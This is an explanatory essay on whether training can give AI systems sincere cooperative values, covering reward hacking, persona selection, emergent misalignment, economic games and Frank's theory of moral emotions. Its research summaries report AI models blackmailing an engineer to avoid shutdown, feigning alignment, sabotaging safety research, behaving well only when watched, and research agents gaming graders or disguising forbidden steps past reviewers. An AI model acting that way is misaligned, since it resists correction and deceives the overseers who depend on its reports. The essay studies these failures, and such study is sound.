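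| Nobody watches or keeps score | Cooperates | Has no reason to choose either | Defects if this helps its goal |

Developers can deliberately set up a task with a faulty score to identify a model that pursues points instead of cooperating, or a round that seems unwatched to identify one that cooperates only when observed. They can run both situations thousands of times and add them to training. Natural selection could not do this, which gives developers an advantage.

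It is hard to make the third model believe that nobody is watching. Suppose it gains 2 points toward its goal by defecting unseen and loses 20 if it is caught. If it thinks the chance of a test is p, defecting is worthwhile only when 2(1 − p) > 20p, so p must be below 1/11, or about 9 per cent. A model that always suspects at least a one-in-ten chance of a test would therefore cooperate in every test. Training it on more supposedly unwatched rounds might make it care about its partner, but it might also make it more suspicious, and the two results would look the same.

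The behavioral selection model, which AI safety researchers proposed in December 2025, generalises this problem. The follow-up post *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* explains it with a causal diagram. A pattern of thinking inside an AI system leads to actions, the actions lead to reward, and the reward affects how much influence the pattern has once people are using the system. The patterns whose actions do the most to get them selected are the most likely to survive training.

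Several different patterns can do equally well by this standard. "Fitness-seekers" want reward, or influence after training, for its own sake. "Schemers" want that influence as a means to some other long-term goal. "Kludges" are collections of narrower aims that happened to score well in training. Caring about a partner could be one of those narrower aims, and human kindness looks like one too.

This analysis shows which motives can survive training, but not which will prevail among those that produce the same behaviour. That depends on other factors, such as which motive is easiest for the network to learn. The post also concedes that the model leaves out reflection, through which a system might revise its own motives, and that reflection could be the main influence on them.

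### When the grader rewards cheating

In practice, a score that rewards the right behaviour often rewards the wrong behaviour too. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes reward hacking as behaviour that earns the most reward while bypassing what the developers intended, as when a student steals the answer sheet to get a high mark.

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that a model may also learn other bad behavior when this happens. They trained a model on programming tasks from Anthropic's real training, rewarding it when its program passed a set of tests. They also gave it information about ways to pass without solving the problem, and it learned to use them. The model then began to behave badly in situations unrelated to passing tests, though it had never been rewarded for doing so. It went along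 with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals, pretended to share its developers' aims and tried to sabotage safety research.

The researchers found three remedies: preventing the cheating, making the model's safety training more varied, and changing the instructions it saw during training. For the third, they told the model that reward hacking was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated on the tests, but its bad behaviour mostly didn't spread beyond them. This makes some sense, since a poker player can also bluff during a game without becoming less honest with friends.

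Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the main result with one of Meta's Llama models. They used 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so that an honest solution would fail, and hinted at two ways to cheat. The model could end the program before any test ran, or recognise each test and return its expected answer. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it ended up cheating almost every time.

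The researchers then tested the models in other situations. In one scenario, a model could blackmail someone to stop the company from installing a system to monitor the model. In another, a trading assistant could expand its own role by framing a human colleague for breaking financial rules. An automated auditor also ran conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour. The five cheating runs scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on a combined measure where higher is worse. When the instructions described reward hacking as aligned behaviour, models that cheated just as much scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

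The reward was the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference alone. How the model interpreted the behaviour seems to have mattered too. It probably learned those interpretations from human text, where people who cheat in one way are often dishonest in others. If rewarding a small dishonesty can make a model behave worse in general, developers who want cooperation might be able to improve its general behaviour by rewarding small kindnesses, provided the model treats them as kindness and not as a way to score points.

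The effect of the instructions is less settled than the spread of bad behaviour. Jose and Stastny mention another 2026 replication that found no measurable benefit from the instructions. Their own experiment used one model and four or five runs per condition.

Jose and Stastny also tried to change how the model viewed cheating before it learned to cheat. They trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents describing reward hacking as a helpful way for developers to find and fix weak tests. Afterwards the model expressed this view when asked, applied it to related questions and defended it in debate. But when it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents, scoring between 0.37 and 0.55. The documents may have strengthened the connection between cheating and bad behaviour that they were supposed to break. The model's stated beliefs poorly predicted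 what it would learn from later rewards.

We can't tell which of the three models in the table we have just by asking it why it cooperates, even if its answers are consistent and well argued.

### Teaching the reasons for good behaviour

Another approach is to teach a model why an action is right as well as rewarding it for the action. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, after earlier tests in which models from several companies sometimes took seriously harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. According to the paper, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer up to 96 per cent of the time.

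When the researchers ran a smaller version of Anthropic's usual training on a smaller model, the rate of bad behaviour fell slightly and soon levelled off. Anthropic explains that this training had been enough for models that mostly chatted with people, but not for models that used tools to act on their own.

The researchers then worked on the content of the training data and found that showing the model examples of good behaviour was often not enough. They had more success when they taught it to explain why some actions were better than others, or gave it fuller descriptions of the character they wanted it to have. In a summary that MarketNews reposted, they gave their overall impression that teaching principles could work better than demonstrations alone, and that using both seemed to work best.

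An example of a model declining to blackmail someone could teach many lessons, such as that blackmail hurts people, that graders dislike it, or that the model shouldn't threaten engineers in emails. If the example also explains what blackmail would do to its victim, the first lesson becomes easier to learn. The explanation doesn't rule out the others, though, because a model can learn to give good reasons without acting on them.

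The result is more persuasive because the training and test situations were rather different. In the final training set, the user faces the dilemma and could reach a reasonable goal by breaking norms or evading oversight. In the blackmail test, the model itself faces the dilemma and has to act. Memorised answers would not easily carry over from one to the other. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the test. That score is weaker evidence than it sounds because the test is published, and a model that recognised the scenario would also behave well.

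### Using AI systems to find better training methods

Developers can also search for training methods much faster than before. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents built from Claude Opus 4.8 to do the searching. The agents worked one at a time on ten problems, including deception, power seeking and reward hacking. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about 30 minutes and used the score to plan its next attempt.

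Chen and colleagues designed the scoring so that superficial fixes would fail. Each problem had three to five tests, and for each test they measured how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score a method closed. They combined these results using the geometric mean, which is zero if any result is zero. A method that closed 80 per cent of the gap on two tests and none on a third would therefore score 0, although its ordinary average would be 53 per cent. Closing half the gap on all three would give 50 per cent by either measure. The researchers also disqualified methods that significantly damaged a model's general abilities and kept one further test secret from the agents.

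The leading method improved on the original model in the secret test for all ten problems. The gains from the best methods also held up on models up to 4.7 times larger. When agents worked toward only one test, the improvement didn't generalise, so the variety of tests was important.

For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the problems. The agents passed the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The agents had an advantage because they could revise their methods after seeing the results, while the people could not. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it somewhat overstates their performance.

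In a smaller study, an agent built from Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. The agent tested over 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used only about 2,400 examples and reached an alignment score of 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released.

Developers have a much stronger tool than evolution did for shaping behaviour that people can measure in several ways. In less time than it takes to raise one litter of foxes, they can try dozens of methods, discard those with bad side effects and test the rest in new situations.

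The same tool is also good at finding whatever else passes the tests. When the researchers asked the agents for better training methods, they caught them cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of these cases, an agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. Others built training data that imitated the format of a test, or disguised a forbidden step to get it past a reviewer. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its problem, and none was among the methods the researchers reported. The checks worked well here, although Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

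Whether a model cooperates sincerely is harder to check because nobody has a good test for it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research could contain serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice, even if no system is trying to deceive anyone. Developers would then be wrongly confident that they had succeeded. For example, a training method that made a model better at recognising tests could improve its scores without making it kinder. In their work on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made a model more aware of being tested. This removes one way for scores to mislead, but it would not reveal a model that suspected it was being tested from the start.

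They also did not test whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. A developer might train a model to be honest and then spend months rewarding it for finishing programming work. If the graders sometimes reward cheating, this later training could undo the honesty training.

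## Can an AI take on evolved human values from human text?

Children inherit genes from their parents, but the stories, gossip and arguments they hear about how people should behave also shape their values. A language model has no genes, but in pretraining it takes in far more of this material than any child could. No evolving species has learned from a written record of another species' moral life. If values can pass through text, an AI system might acquire kindness without going through the conditions that made kindness useful to human ancestors.

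### Learning characters from text

To predict human writing well, a network has to learn about the people in it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) illustrates this with a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself. To predict what David does next, a network needs some representation of what he wants and how much he cares about Linda. By predicting a lot of text like this, it learns to simulate a wide range of characters, or personas.

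Some of the people described in human text value cooperation for its own sake. Novels and memoirs portray people who won't cheat a customer who can't count, including how they act when nobody is watching and how they explain themselves afterwards. Evolution took many generations to produce such people, but a network only has to learn how they behave. It also learns to predict swindlers and tyrants, so pretraining alone doesn't determine which kind of character an AI will act as.

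In later training, developers give the network conversations between a user and an "Assistant" and adjust its weights to make the Assistant's replies better. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, propose that this mostly refines a character the network can already portray. When training reinforces a reply, the Assistant becomes more like the sort of person who would have given it.

One version of this idea treats training as Bayesian updating. The network starts with a probability for each character the Assistant might be, and every example raises the probability of the characters most likely to have produced it. For example, if training shows the Assistant writing insecure code that nobody asked for, the characters most likely to write such code become more probable.

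| | Honest expert | Careless coder | Saboteur |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Probability before training** | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| **Chance of writing such code** | 1% | 20% | 60% |
| **Probability after one example** | 27% | 55% | 18% |
| **Probability after two examples** | 1% | 49% | 49% |
| **Probability after three examples** | 0.03% | 25% | 75% |

Each example multiplies a character's probability by its chance of writing the code, and the results are then rescaled to add up to 100 per cent. If the user had asked for insecure code to teach a class about security, the honest expert would have written it too, so the three chances would be about equal and the probabilities would hardly change.

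Descriptions of an AI character can also change how a model plays it. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model on statements that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it used German, although it had not been trained on any examples of Pangolin doing so.

The stories about AI in human text are part of what a model inherits. Marks and colleagues started a reply for Claude Opus 4 with words about hiding a secret goal, and the model went on to say that the goal was making paperclips, a standard example in writing about dangerous AI. They doubt that Claude's training after pretraining rewarded an interest in paperclips. They also cite a 2026 study in which adding descriptions of well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining text made the finished assistant behave better, while adding descriptions of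 malign ones made it behave worse.

### One character or many habits?

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, a result they called emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that neither secure code nor insecure code presented as educational had this effect. We would expect this from the three-character example. A network has room to store insecure coding as a separate habit, but here the training changed much more than how the model wrote code.

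In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect after training models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, it first suggested robbing a bank. Rewarding wrong answers through reinforcement learning also produced broad misalignment. The researchers suggest that, because rewards carry so little information, this training may draw on something the model already represents.

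Researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a network's internal activity into many simpler patterns called features, to study the misalignment. The feature that most strongly controlled it responded, in ordinary text, to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Training the insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code also removed nearly all its misaligned answers.

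Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated this work on four models with public weights in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. After being trained on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, the models gave misaligned answers 17 to 35 per cent of the time, compared with less than 0.5 per cent after training on good advice. In one model, strengthening a single feature raised the rate to 62 per cent without any harmful training.

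Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found many stories about villains and domination. Training on the documents themselves did not reliably cause misalignment, but training on AI-written questions and answers based on them did. Persona selection could explain this, because a story about a villain gives little evidence about what the Assistant is like. The style of AI-written text may also have contributed.

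Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute that the model switches to an evil character. They measured how similar 822 prompts were to the harmful training data, using the model's internal activity before that training. The less similar a prompt was, the less evil the trained model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between dissimilarity and evil across 12 combinations of model and data. Models simply told to act evil showed no such pattern. Changing the format but keeping the content, for example by rewriting medical advice as computer code, roughly halved the misalignment.

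It is also unclear how easily the effect can be reversed. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on bad financial advice and then on good advice. About 40 good examples seemed to realign the model and make it resistant to more bad advice. But the good answers were longer than the bad ones, and once the researchers made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again.

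These results are hard to explain if a model learns only separate habits, since training on code changed its answers about people and power. But a complete change of character doesn't fit well either. The Bayesian predictor in the table would assign almost all its probability to the saboteur long before 5,400 examples, yet the trained models still gave mostly acceptable answers. The models seem to have learned something broader than a habit but less unified than a person's character. If kindness generalizes in the same way, rewarding it in some situations should increase it most in similar ones.

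### Predicting friendliness without being friendly

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that language models learn a great deal about people, but deny that this makes the models similar to people. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* points out that you can predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk. It compares pretraining to locking a person in a box with trillions of examples of alien conversation and making them predict what the aliens say next. Eventually, the person might know exactly when one alien would comfort another, without feeling any concern for either.

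A child says "I'm hungry" because she is hungry, but a network learns to produce the phrase where people in its training text would have used it. Its training score doesn't depend on whether it feels anything. The network also has to predict cruel people as accurately as kind ones, so it can't simply share the values of the people it predicts. If it developed goals of its own, they could differ from those of the Assistant, the character it plays, as much as an actress's goals differ from her character's.

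Marks and colleagues partly answer this by distinguishing the network from the Assistant. We can call David in the story selfish without implying anything about the author, and similarly the Assistant could be kind even if the network is not. Users deal mainly with the Assistant, so its kindness might be enough.

Whether an AI can take on human values from text depends on whether the network has its own goals. On one view, the network is like an alien actor that could drop the role or distort it, as a man playing Hamlet might make the prince call for higher pay for actors. On the opposite view, it is like the laws of physics in a simulated world, which have no goals for the people in it. Marks and colleagues are unsure which view is closer to the truth, but they think training tends to reuse what a network already has, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones for different purposes.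 A network that can already portray people pursuing goals has less need to develop its own.

An intermediate possibility is that a model misleads users by switching between honest characters. Suppose developers train a model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, and it can portray either Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. It could normally portray Alice but switch to Bob whenever someone mentions those Olympics. Bob would truthfully say he doesn't know about them, and the user would be misled even though neither character lied. Making every character honest would therefore not be enough to make the system honest.

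In one test of where a model's preferences lie, Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was tossing a coin to choose the model's next task. Heads meant a probability problem about dice, and tails meant writing a program to help poison a city's water. The model predicted heads 88 per cent of the time and tails 1 per cent. Before its later training, the model usually gave the two outcomes in such tests about equal probability. The preferences of the Assistant character had therefore affected text the model was writing as the user. The network may have acquired those preferences itself, or the character's traits may have affected everything the network wrote, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

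Heavier reinforcement learning might change the answer. A reader commenting on *the persona selection model* on the forum LessWrong suggested that such training could distort the existing character instead of selecting another. Marks and colleagues did not notice their account becoming less accurate in 2025, when developers greatly expanded reinforcement learning, but they think this could plausibly happen in future.

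### Why people feel what they predict

Humans also have to predict one another, and they often end up caring about the people they predict. *Human Values Are Contingent*, another page by Yudkowsky and Soares, offers a guess about why. Human ancestors needed to know who would help them and who would betray them. Brains are hard to predict, but each person had a similar brain to use as a model. They could imagine having another person's knowledge and preferences, and see what they would then think. Evolution didn't completely separate this imagining from their own feelings, which is why we wince when someone else drops a rock on their toe.

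A network doesn't start with a humanlike brain that it can use in this way. It has no toes or pain signals, so it must learn about human pain as a fact about something unlike itself. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that it could become very good at predicting suffering without being bothered by it.

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that empathy arises more easily than this. A brain can't experience every situation, so it learns to estimate how rewarding new ones will be. If it represents "I am being hugged" and "she is being hugged" in similar ways, some of the value of the first may carry over to the second. Even a creature with purely selfish rewards would then feel something for others. Evolution could build on this empathy or restrict it to exclude rivals.

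Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replies in *Against empathy-by-default* that learning would soon correct the mistake. Adults who like tofu don't automatically like feta, even though the two look similar, and they don't confuse eating tofu with watching a friend eat it.

A very simple learner shows both points. Suppose it estimates the reward from a hug as a + b when it receives the hug, and as a when someone else does. Both a and b start at 0, and each hug it receives gives a reward of 1. If it learns only from hugs it receives, gradient descent raises a and b equally until each is 0.5, so it expects a reward of 0.5 when someone else is hugged, as Millidge would predict. But if it also learns that other people's hugs bring it no reward, a falls to 0 and b rises to 1, and its concern for others disappears, as Byrnes would predict.

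One commenter objected that the carry-over might not be a mistake in a very social species. If a child eats better when its parents are well, their welfare predicts its own. Byrnes answered that people usually drop such lessons when circumstances change. For example, he learned as a child that he must not drive, but started driving without hesitation once he was old enough.

Byrnes accepts that people simulate one another's minds by default, but he points out that a torturer can do this too. He thinks lasting concern needs some further evolved mechanism. If he is right, developers can't expect an AI system to become empathetic just because it learns to understand people.

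Marks and colleagues report that a trained language model represents the Assistant with many of the same features it uses for human characters. So a network that starts without shared machinery may acquire some from text. Byrnes's argument implies that this would help the network understand pain but wouldn't give it a reason to prevent it. The model could still act to prevent pain, because the Assistant resembles people who are kind and would do so.

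### Models in economic games

Economic games allow a more direct comparison because researchers have decades of results from human players. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) tested 12 models, all with public weights and much smaller than the leading systems.

In the public goods game, four players each receive 20 points per round and decide how many to contribute to a common pool. Each contributed point gives each player 0.4 points, so the group gets back 1.6 points but the contributor loses 0.6. In the dictator game, one player divides some points and the other has to accept the split. In the ultimatum game, the other player can refuse the split, and then both get nothing.

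| Measure | Typical human result | Models that matched it |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods contribution, round 1 | 50% | 8 of 11 |
| Public goods contribution, round 10 | 15% | 0 of 11 |
| Share given in the dictator game | 28% | 0 of 12 |
| Share offered in the ultimatum game | 40% | 1 of 12 |
| Cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma | 20–50% | 0 of 12 |

The models often started like people and then behaved differently. Human contributions usually fall as the game goes on, because many people give only if others do. But of the 11 models with complete results, seven contributed more by the end, three the same, and one less. In the prisoner's dilemma, ten of the 12 models cooperated in at least 73 per cent of rounds, and the other two in at most 7 per cent.

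AI models can contribute as much as people to a shared pool but differ in how they enforce cooperation. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that Llama-3.3-70B contributed an average of 18.71 tokens in a public goods game, compared with 18.3 for people. But people punished others 1.66 times for every reward they gave, while every model tested rewarded more often than it punished. These models seem to have picked up human generosity with less of the resentment that helps protect it from exploitation. Their later training as helpful assistants might be one reason.

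Some of the apparent generosity was probably just a failure to respond to the payoffs. In one version of Bin Tareaf's ultimatum game, a player who refused an offer received 40 points, yet the model Qwen3-8B still accepted offers of 10.

Small changes to the instructions also had large effects. Reversing the order of the two choices reduced cooperation by 58 percentage points in one model and 40 in another. Describing the player as self-interested eliminated cooperation in two models. Someone who valued cooperation for its own sake wouldn't stop cooperating because "defect" was listed first, so these results are evidence that those models don't firmly value cooperation.

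A larger model might cooperate no matter how the researchers arranged the choices. This would show that its behaviour was stable, but not that it valued cooperation, because a model that consistently portrayed a cooperative person would make the same choices. A model also can't exchange the points in these games for anything, so it may not give up anything it wants by sharing them.

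## Why would partly hidden minds favour sincere moral emotions?

People face a similar problem with one another, because a generous act doesn't reveal whether someone is kind or calculating. But early humans could notice a blush, a hesitation or a flash of temper, which people find hard to control. The economist Robert Frank argued that these partial clues helped moral emotions evolve, because people who sincerely felt such emotions could attract better partners than people who only calculated.

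### How a feeling can work like a promise

Suppose two people could earn more by running a shop together than by working alone, but either could steal from the till without the other finding out. If both act only on self-interest, each expects the other to steal, so they never open the shop. Promising not to steal doesn't help, because neither would lose anything by breaking the promise. A partner who would feel terrible about stealing solves the problem, provided the other person can tell.

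Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, asks whether even a selfish person would want a conscience. He points out that a blush can expose a lie and embarrass the liar, but that a reputation as a blusher can be a great advantage where people need trust. His 1988 book, *Passions Within Reason*, develops the idea into a general theory of the emotions. Collins (2012), in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, explains that guilt holds people back when they would gain by cheating, and anger makes them punish a cheat even when they would lose less by letting it go.

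For example, a farmer whose neighbour steals a sheep worth 10 might have to spend 15 to get it back. A calculating farmer would give up, and a neighbour who knew this could keep stealing. A farmer with a fierce temper would go after the thief anyway, so neighbours who know him leave his sheep alone. Loyalty works similarly. A husband who would stay with his wife through a long illness is a safer partner than one who would reconsider the marriage each year.

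All these feelings can make people act against their own interests. The benefit comes before they act, when others decide how to treat them, so it depends on others being able to detect the feeling.

Frank built on older work about bargaining. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling argued that people can gain by limiting their own freedom. A buyer who cannot pay more than a certain price may get a better deal than one who can. Jack Hirshleifer applied this idea to emotions in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises*, published the same year as Frank's paper.

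An experiment on anger supports part of the theory. In *The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions*, people decided how much money to offer another player after reading that player's threat and watching a clip of a face. An angry face raised offers when the threat was a demand for 70 per cent of the money, which was not very believable, but made no difference when the demand was for an even split, which was already believable. Angry faces seem to help most when words alone are unconvincing. The result also suggests that hidden minds can favour vengefulness as well as kindness.

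*Emotions as strategic signals* objects that Frank's game theory relies on an idea from the philosopher David Gauthier, that a rational agent would adopt and keep to a policy of cooperating with others who have the same policy. Critics of Gauthier reply that when the time comes to act, the agent still does better by defecting, whatever it planned earlier. This is a serious problem for a theory of rational choice, but less serious for a theory of evolution. A person who would feel guilty enough about cheating doesn't want the extra 2 points, so she needs no further reason to refuse them. Selection then depends on how well people with that feeling do over their lives.

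### How accurate do people's judgements need to be?

Suppose a population contains honest agents, who never cheat, and mimics, who try to look honest and always cheat. When two agents meet, either can refuse to trade, in which case both get 1 point. If two honest agents trade, each gets 3. If a mimic trades with an honest agent, the mimic gets 5 and the honest agent gets 0. Two mimics who trade get 1 each. Honest agents trade only with partners they judge to be honest, and each judgement is right with probability q. Mimics will trade with anyone.

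Judging a partner's intentions is useful because players can refuse to play. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* points out that knowing a partner's intentions doesn't help a selfish player who has to play anyway.

First, consider a population in which almost everyone is honest. Two honest agents trade only if both judge correctly, which happens with probability q². Their average payoff is therefore 3q² + 1(1 − q²), or 1 + 2q². A rare mimic fools its partner with probability 1 − q and gets 5, and otherwise gets 1, for an average of 5 − 4q. Honesty does better when

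1 + 2q² > 5 − 4q.

This simplifies to (q + 1)² > 3, so q must be greater than √3 − 1, or about 0.73. At or below that accuracy, mimics do at least as well as honest agents even when almost everyone is honest.

Honest agents also have to become common in the first place. At q = 0.9, an honest agent averages 2.62 points with other honest agents but only 0.9 with mimics, because it refuses nine mimics in ten and gets nothing from the tenth. A mimic averages 1.4 with honest agents and 1 with other mimics. If p is the share of honest agents in the population, they do better than mimics when

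2.62p + 0.9(1 − p) > 1.4p + 1(1 − p).

This requires p to be above 0.1/1.32, or about 8 per cent.

| Accuracy (q) | Honest agent's payoff among honest agents | Rare mimic's payoff | Share of honest agents needed for honesty to spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1.72 | 2.60 | Cannot spread |
| 0.75 | 2.13 | 2.00 | 67% |
| 0.80 | 2.28 | 1.80 | 29% |
| 0.90 | 2.62 | 1.40 | 8% |
| 0.95 | 2.81 | 1.20 | 3% |

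Below these shares, honest agents meet too few others like themselves to make up for what they lose to mimics. They could get past this point if they lived near one another, as relatives often do, or if honesty had already become common for some other reason.

In Frank's own model, an agent also gives something up to judge a partner. Suppose a thorough check is always right but takes 0.25 points from the agent who makes it. The check saves an honest agent 1 point whenever it exposes a mimic, so it is worthwhile only if more than a quarter of partners are mimics. When mimics are rarer than that, honest agents stop checking and mimics do well again, until they become common enough that checking resumes and they do badly. We would therefore expect a lasting minority of mimics, which is much more like human society than a population in which everyone is honest.

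### Can strangers recognise a cooperator?

In 1993, Frank, Gilovich and Regan tested whether people can make these judgements about strangers. They put 99 participants into groups of three and let each group talk for 30 minutes. Participants knew that they would then play a prisoner's dilemma, and they could make promises but not enforce them. Each participant chose whether to cooperate with each of the other two, and predicted what they would do. A player got $3 for defecting against a cooperator, $2 for mutual cooperation, $1 for mutual defection and nothing for cooperating with a defector. The 198 predictions were more accurate than chance.

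Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, ran three similar studies and combined them with the original and two earlier replications. They measured accuracy with an odds ratio, which divides the odds that people predict cooperation from someone who cooperates by the odds that they predict it from someone who defects. Guessing would give a ratio of 1. Two of the new studies gave ratios of 2.2 and 4.0, but the third gave 0.9, no better than chance. The combined ratio was 2.19, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.34 to 3.57.

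People can therefore tell something about a stranger's intentions, even when the stranger has a reason to mislead them, but this may not be enough for Frank's theory. If people recognise cooperators and defectors with the same accuracy, q, the odds ratio equals (q/(1 − q))², so a ratio of 2.19 gives an accuracy of about 0.60. The top of the confidence interval gives only about 0.65. With the payoffs in the 1993 experiment, honest people need an accuracy of about 0.73 to do better than mimics, the same as in the example above.

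Fehr and Fischbacher (2005), in *Altruists with Green Beards*, made a similar objection using players' earnings. They agreed that people predict one another's choices better than chance, and said this is because many people cooperate only on certain conditions. But selfish players still earned more than these conditional cooperators, so they concluded that evolution would favour the selfish players. In a reply, *Altruists with Green Beards: Still Kicking?* (2005), Frank denied that their theory or experiments threatened his account. But earnings are the right thing to measure by a standard he had proposed earlier, that economists should credit people with unselfish tastes only if those tastes plausibly don't handicap them in competition for resources.

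But a conversation between strangers may be too short for a fair test. Human ancestors spent years among the same people and saw them tired, frightened and tempted. In one of the earlier replications, the few participants who already knew each other predicted every choice correctly. In the first of Sparks and colleagues' studies, though, acquaintances were right 70 per cent of the time, and chance would have given about 75 per cent.

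People also seem to be worse at predicting their partners' choices when they don't know that a game is coming. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, asked 105 students to chat in groups of three for ten minutes, then surprised them with a prisoner's dilemma. The students correctly guessed 109 of the 206 choices their partners made toward them, compared with about 108 expected by chance. They mostly expected their partners to make the same choice they made themselves. People who watched a video of the conversation without knowing about the game did slightly better, though the difference could have been due to chance.

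Manson and colleagues note that announcing the game and allowing promises turns the task into detecting liars. This might explain some of the difference between the experiments. They cite an earlier study in which people who smiled more while promising to cooperate were more likely to keep their word than people who showed contempt. Frank's theory could still hold if people are bad at judging general character but good at judging a particular promise, since someone choosing a partner can ask for a promise first. But people would need to be more accurate than participants were in most of these experiments.

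### Why don't cheats learn to fake it?

Actors can cry on demand, and confidence tricksters make a living from seeming sincere. In Manson and colleagues' study, partners were more likely to expect cooperation from students who scored higher on a questionnaire about callous and manipulative traits, once the researchers controlled for each partner's own choice. People also respond to signs of remorse that take almost no effort. Eric Schniter observes that people known to have broken someone's trust often win it back with promises and apologies.

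Biologists call a related difficulty the green-beard problem. William Hamilton imagined a gene that gave its carriers a visible feature, let them recognise it in others and made them help anyone who had it. Richard Dawkins later used a green beard as the example. Bearded helpers would do well by helping one another, until a mutant appeared that had the beard but didn't help. It would receive the same help without giving any, and its descendants would replace the helpers.

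According to Koliofotis (2021), in *The red-beard evolutionary explanation of human sociality*, the biologists Gardner and West found that defectors who look just like cooperators would take over if they were added to Frank's 1987 model. His model includes only cooperators who tend to look trustworthy and defectors who tend not to.

Manson and colleagues point out that a signal won't stay honest just because it is hard to fake, since selection would favour any mutation that let defectors produce it as easily as cooperators do. They suggest that an endless arms race between better fakes and more suspicious observers could still produce frequent cooperation with occasional exploitation.

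Frank replies that the signs of emotion come from a complicated mechanism, so a defector who lacks the emotion is unlikely to acquire them all through a chance mutation. The philosophers Heath and Rioux think a mutant could more easily start with a cooperator's emotions and expressions and lose only the tendency to cooperate.

Koliofotis defends Frank by looking at what produces the behaviour. If sympathy causes both a person's help and the concern on her face, a mutation that stops the help by weakening her sympathy will also change her expression. He calls this a red-beard explanation, to distinguish it from models that assume a link between the signal and the behaviour. Such an expression is honest because of how bodies work, and it doesn't have to burden the person who makes it or be backed by a threat of punishment.

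This argument works only if mutations change how much people help by changing the emotions that motivate helping. A mutation could instead make people less likely to act on their sympathy without changing how they express it. Most people, for example, have felt sorry for a beggar and walked past. Koliofotis answers that evolution usually modifies existing mechanisms, so the parts of the brain that produce helping probably overlap with those that produce expressions. This overlap would make it harder, but not impossible, for evolution to change one without the other.

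In humans, evolution connected expressions of concern to helpful actions before anyone relied on those expressions as a signal. We can't assume that an AI system has a similar link. A language model learns from text how people write when they feel guilty, and learns from later training which actions earn rewards. Different parts of the network could control the writing and the actions. Research on emergent misalignment suggests that these parts may partly overlap, since strengthening a single feature changed many kinds of behaviour. But developers would have to test whether a model's expressions of concern and its helpful actions have the same cause.

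### Could reputation do the work alone?

Another objection is that early humans didn't need to read emotions, because they could remember who had cheated. They would probably meet the same people again, so treating every encounter as the start of a relationship could have been a sensible default. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma described at the beginning, a player with a δ of 0.9 lost 16 points by defecting at once against a partner who would never forgive it. In a single game with the same partner, cooperating scores only 2 points less than defecting. If r is the chance that an encounter will lead to a relationship, cooperating is better when 16r > 2(1 − r), so r only has to be above 1/9, or about 11 per cent.

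This might also explain why people cooperate in supposedly anonymous experiments. Sparks and colleagues doubt that students who have just talked face to face believe their choices can't affect them later. They also cite research in which pictures of eyes made people more cooperative, even though nobody was watching.

Matt Ridley, a science writer sympathetic to Frank, replies that even if people give to charity only to improve their reputations, we still have to explain why giving has that effect. Observers may treat generosity as evidence of character, in which case they are already looking for sincere people. Or they may want to deal with people who give things away, whatever their motives.

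As a further answer, Frank suggests that moral emotions originally helped people control their impulses. This also explains how emotional signals could have begun, even though the first person to blush when lying would have gained nothing from it if nobody knew what a blush meant. On his account, the visible signs came later, as side effects of the emotions, and others gradually learned to connect them with the feelings. Selection began to refine the signs for communication only after that.

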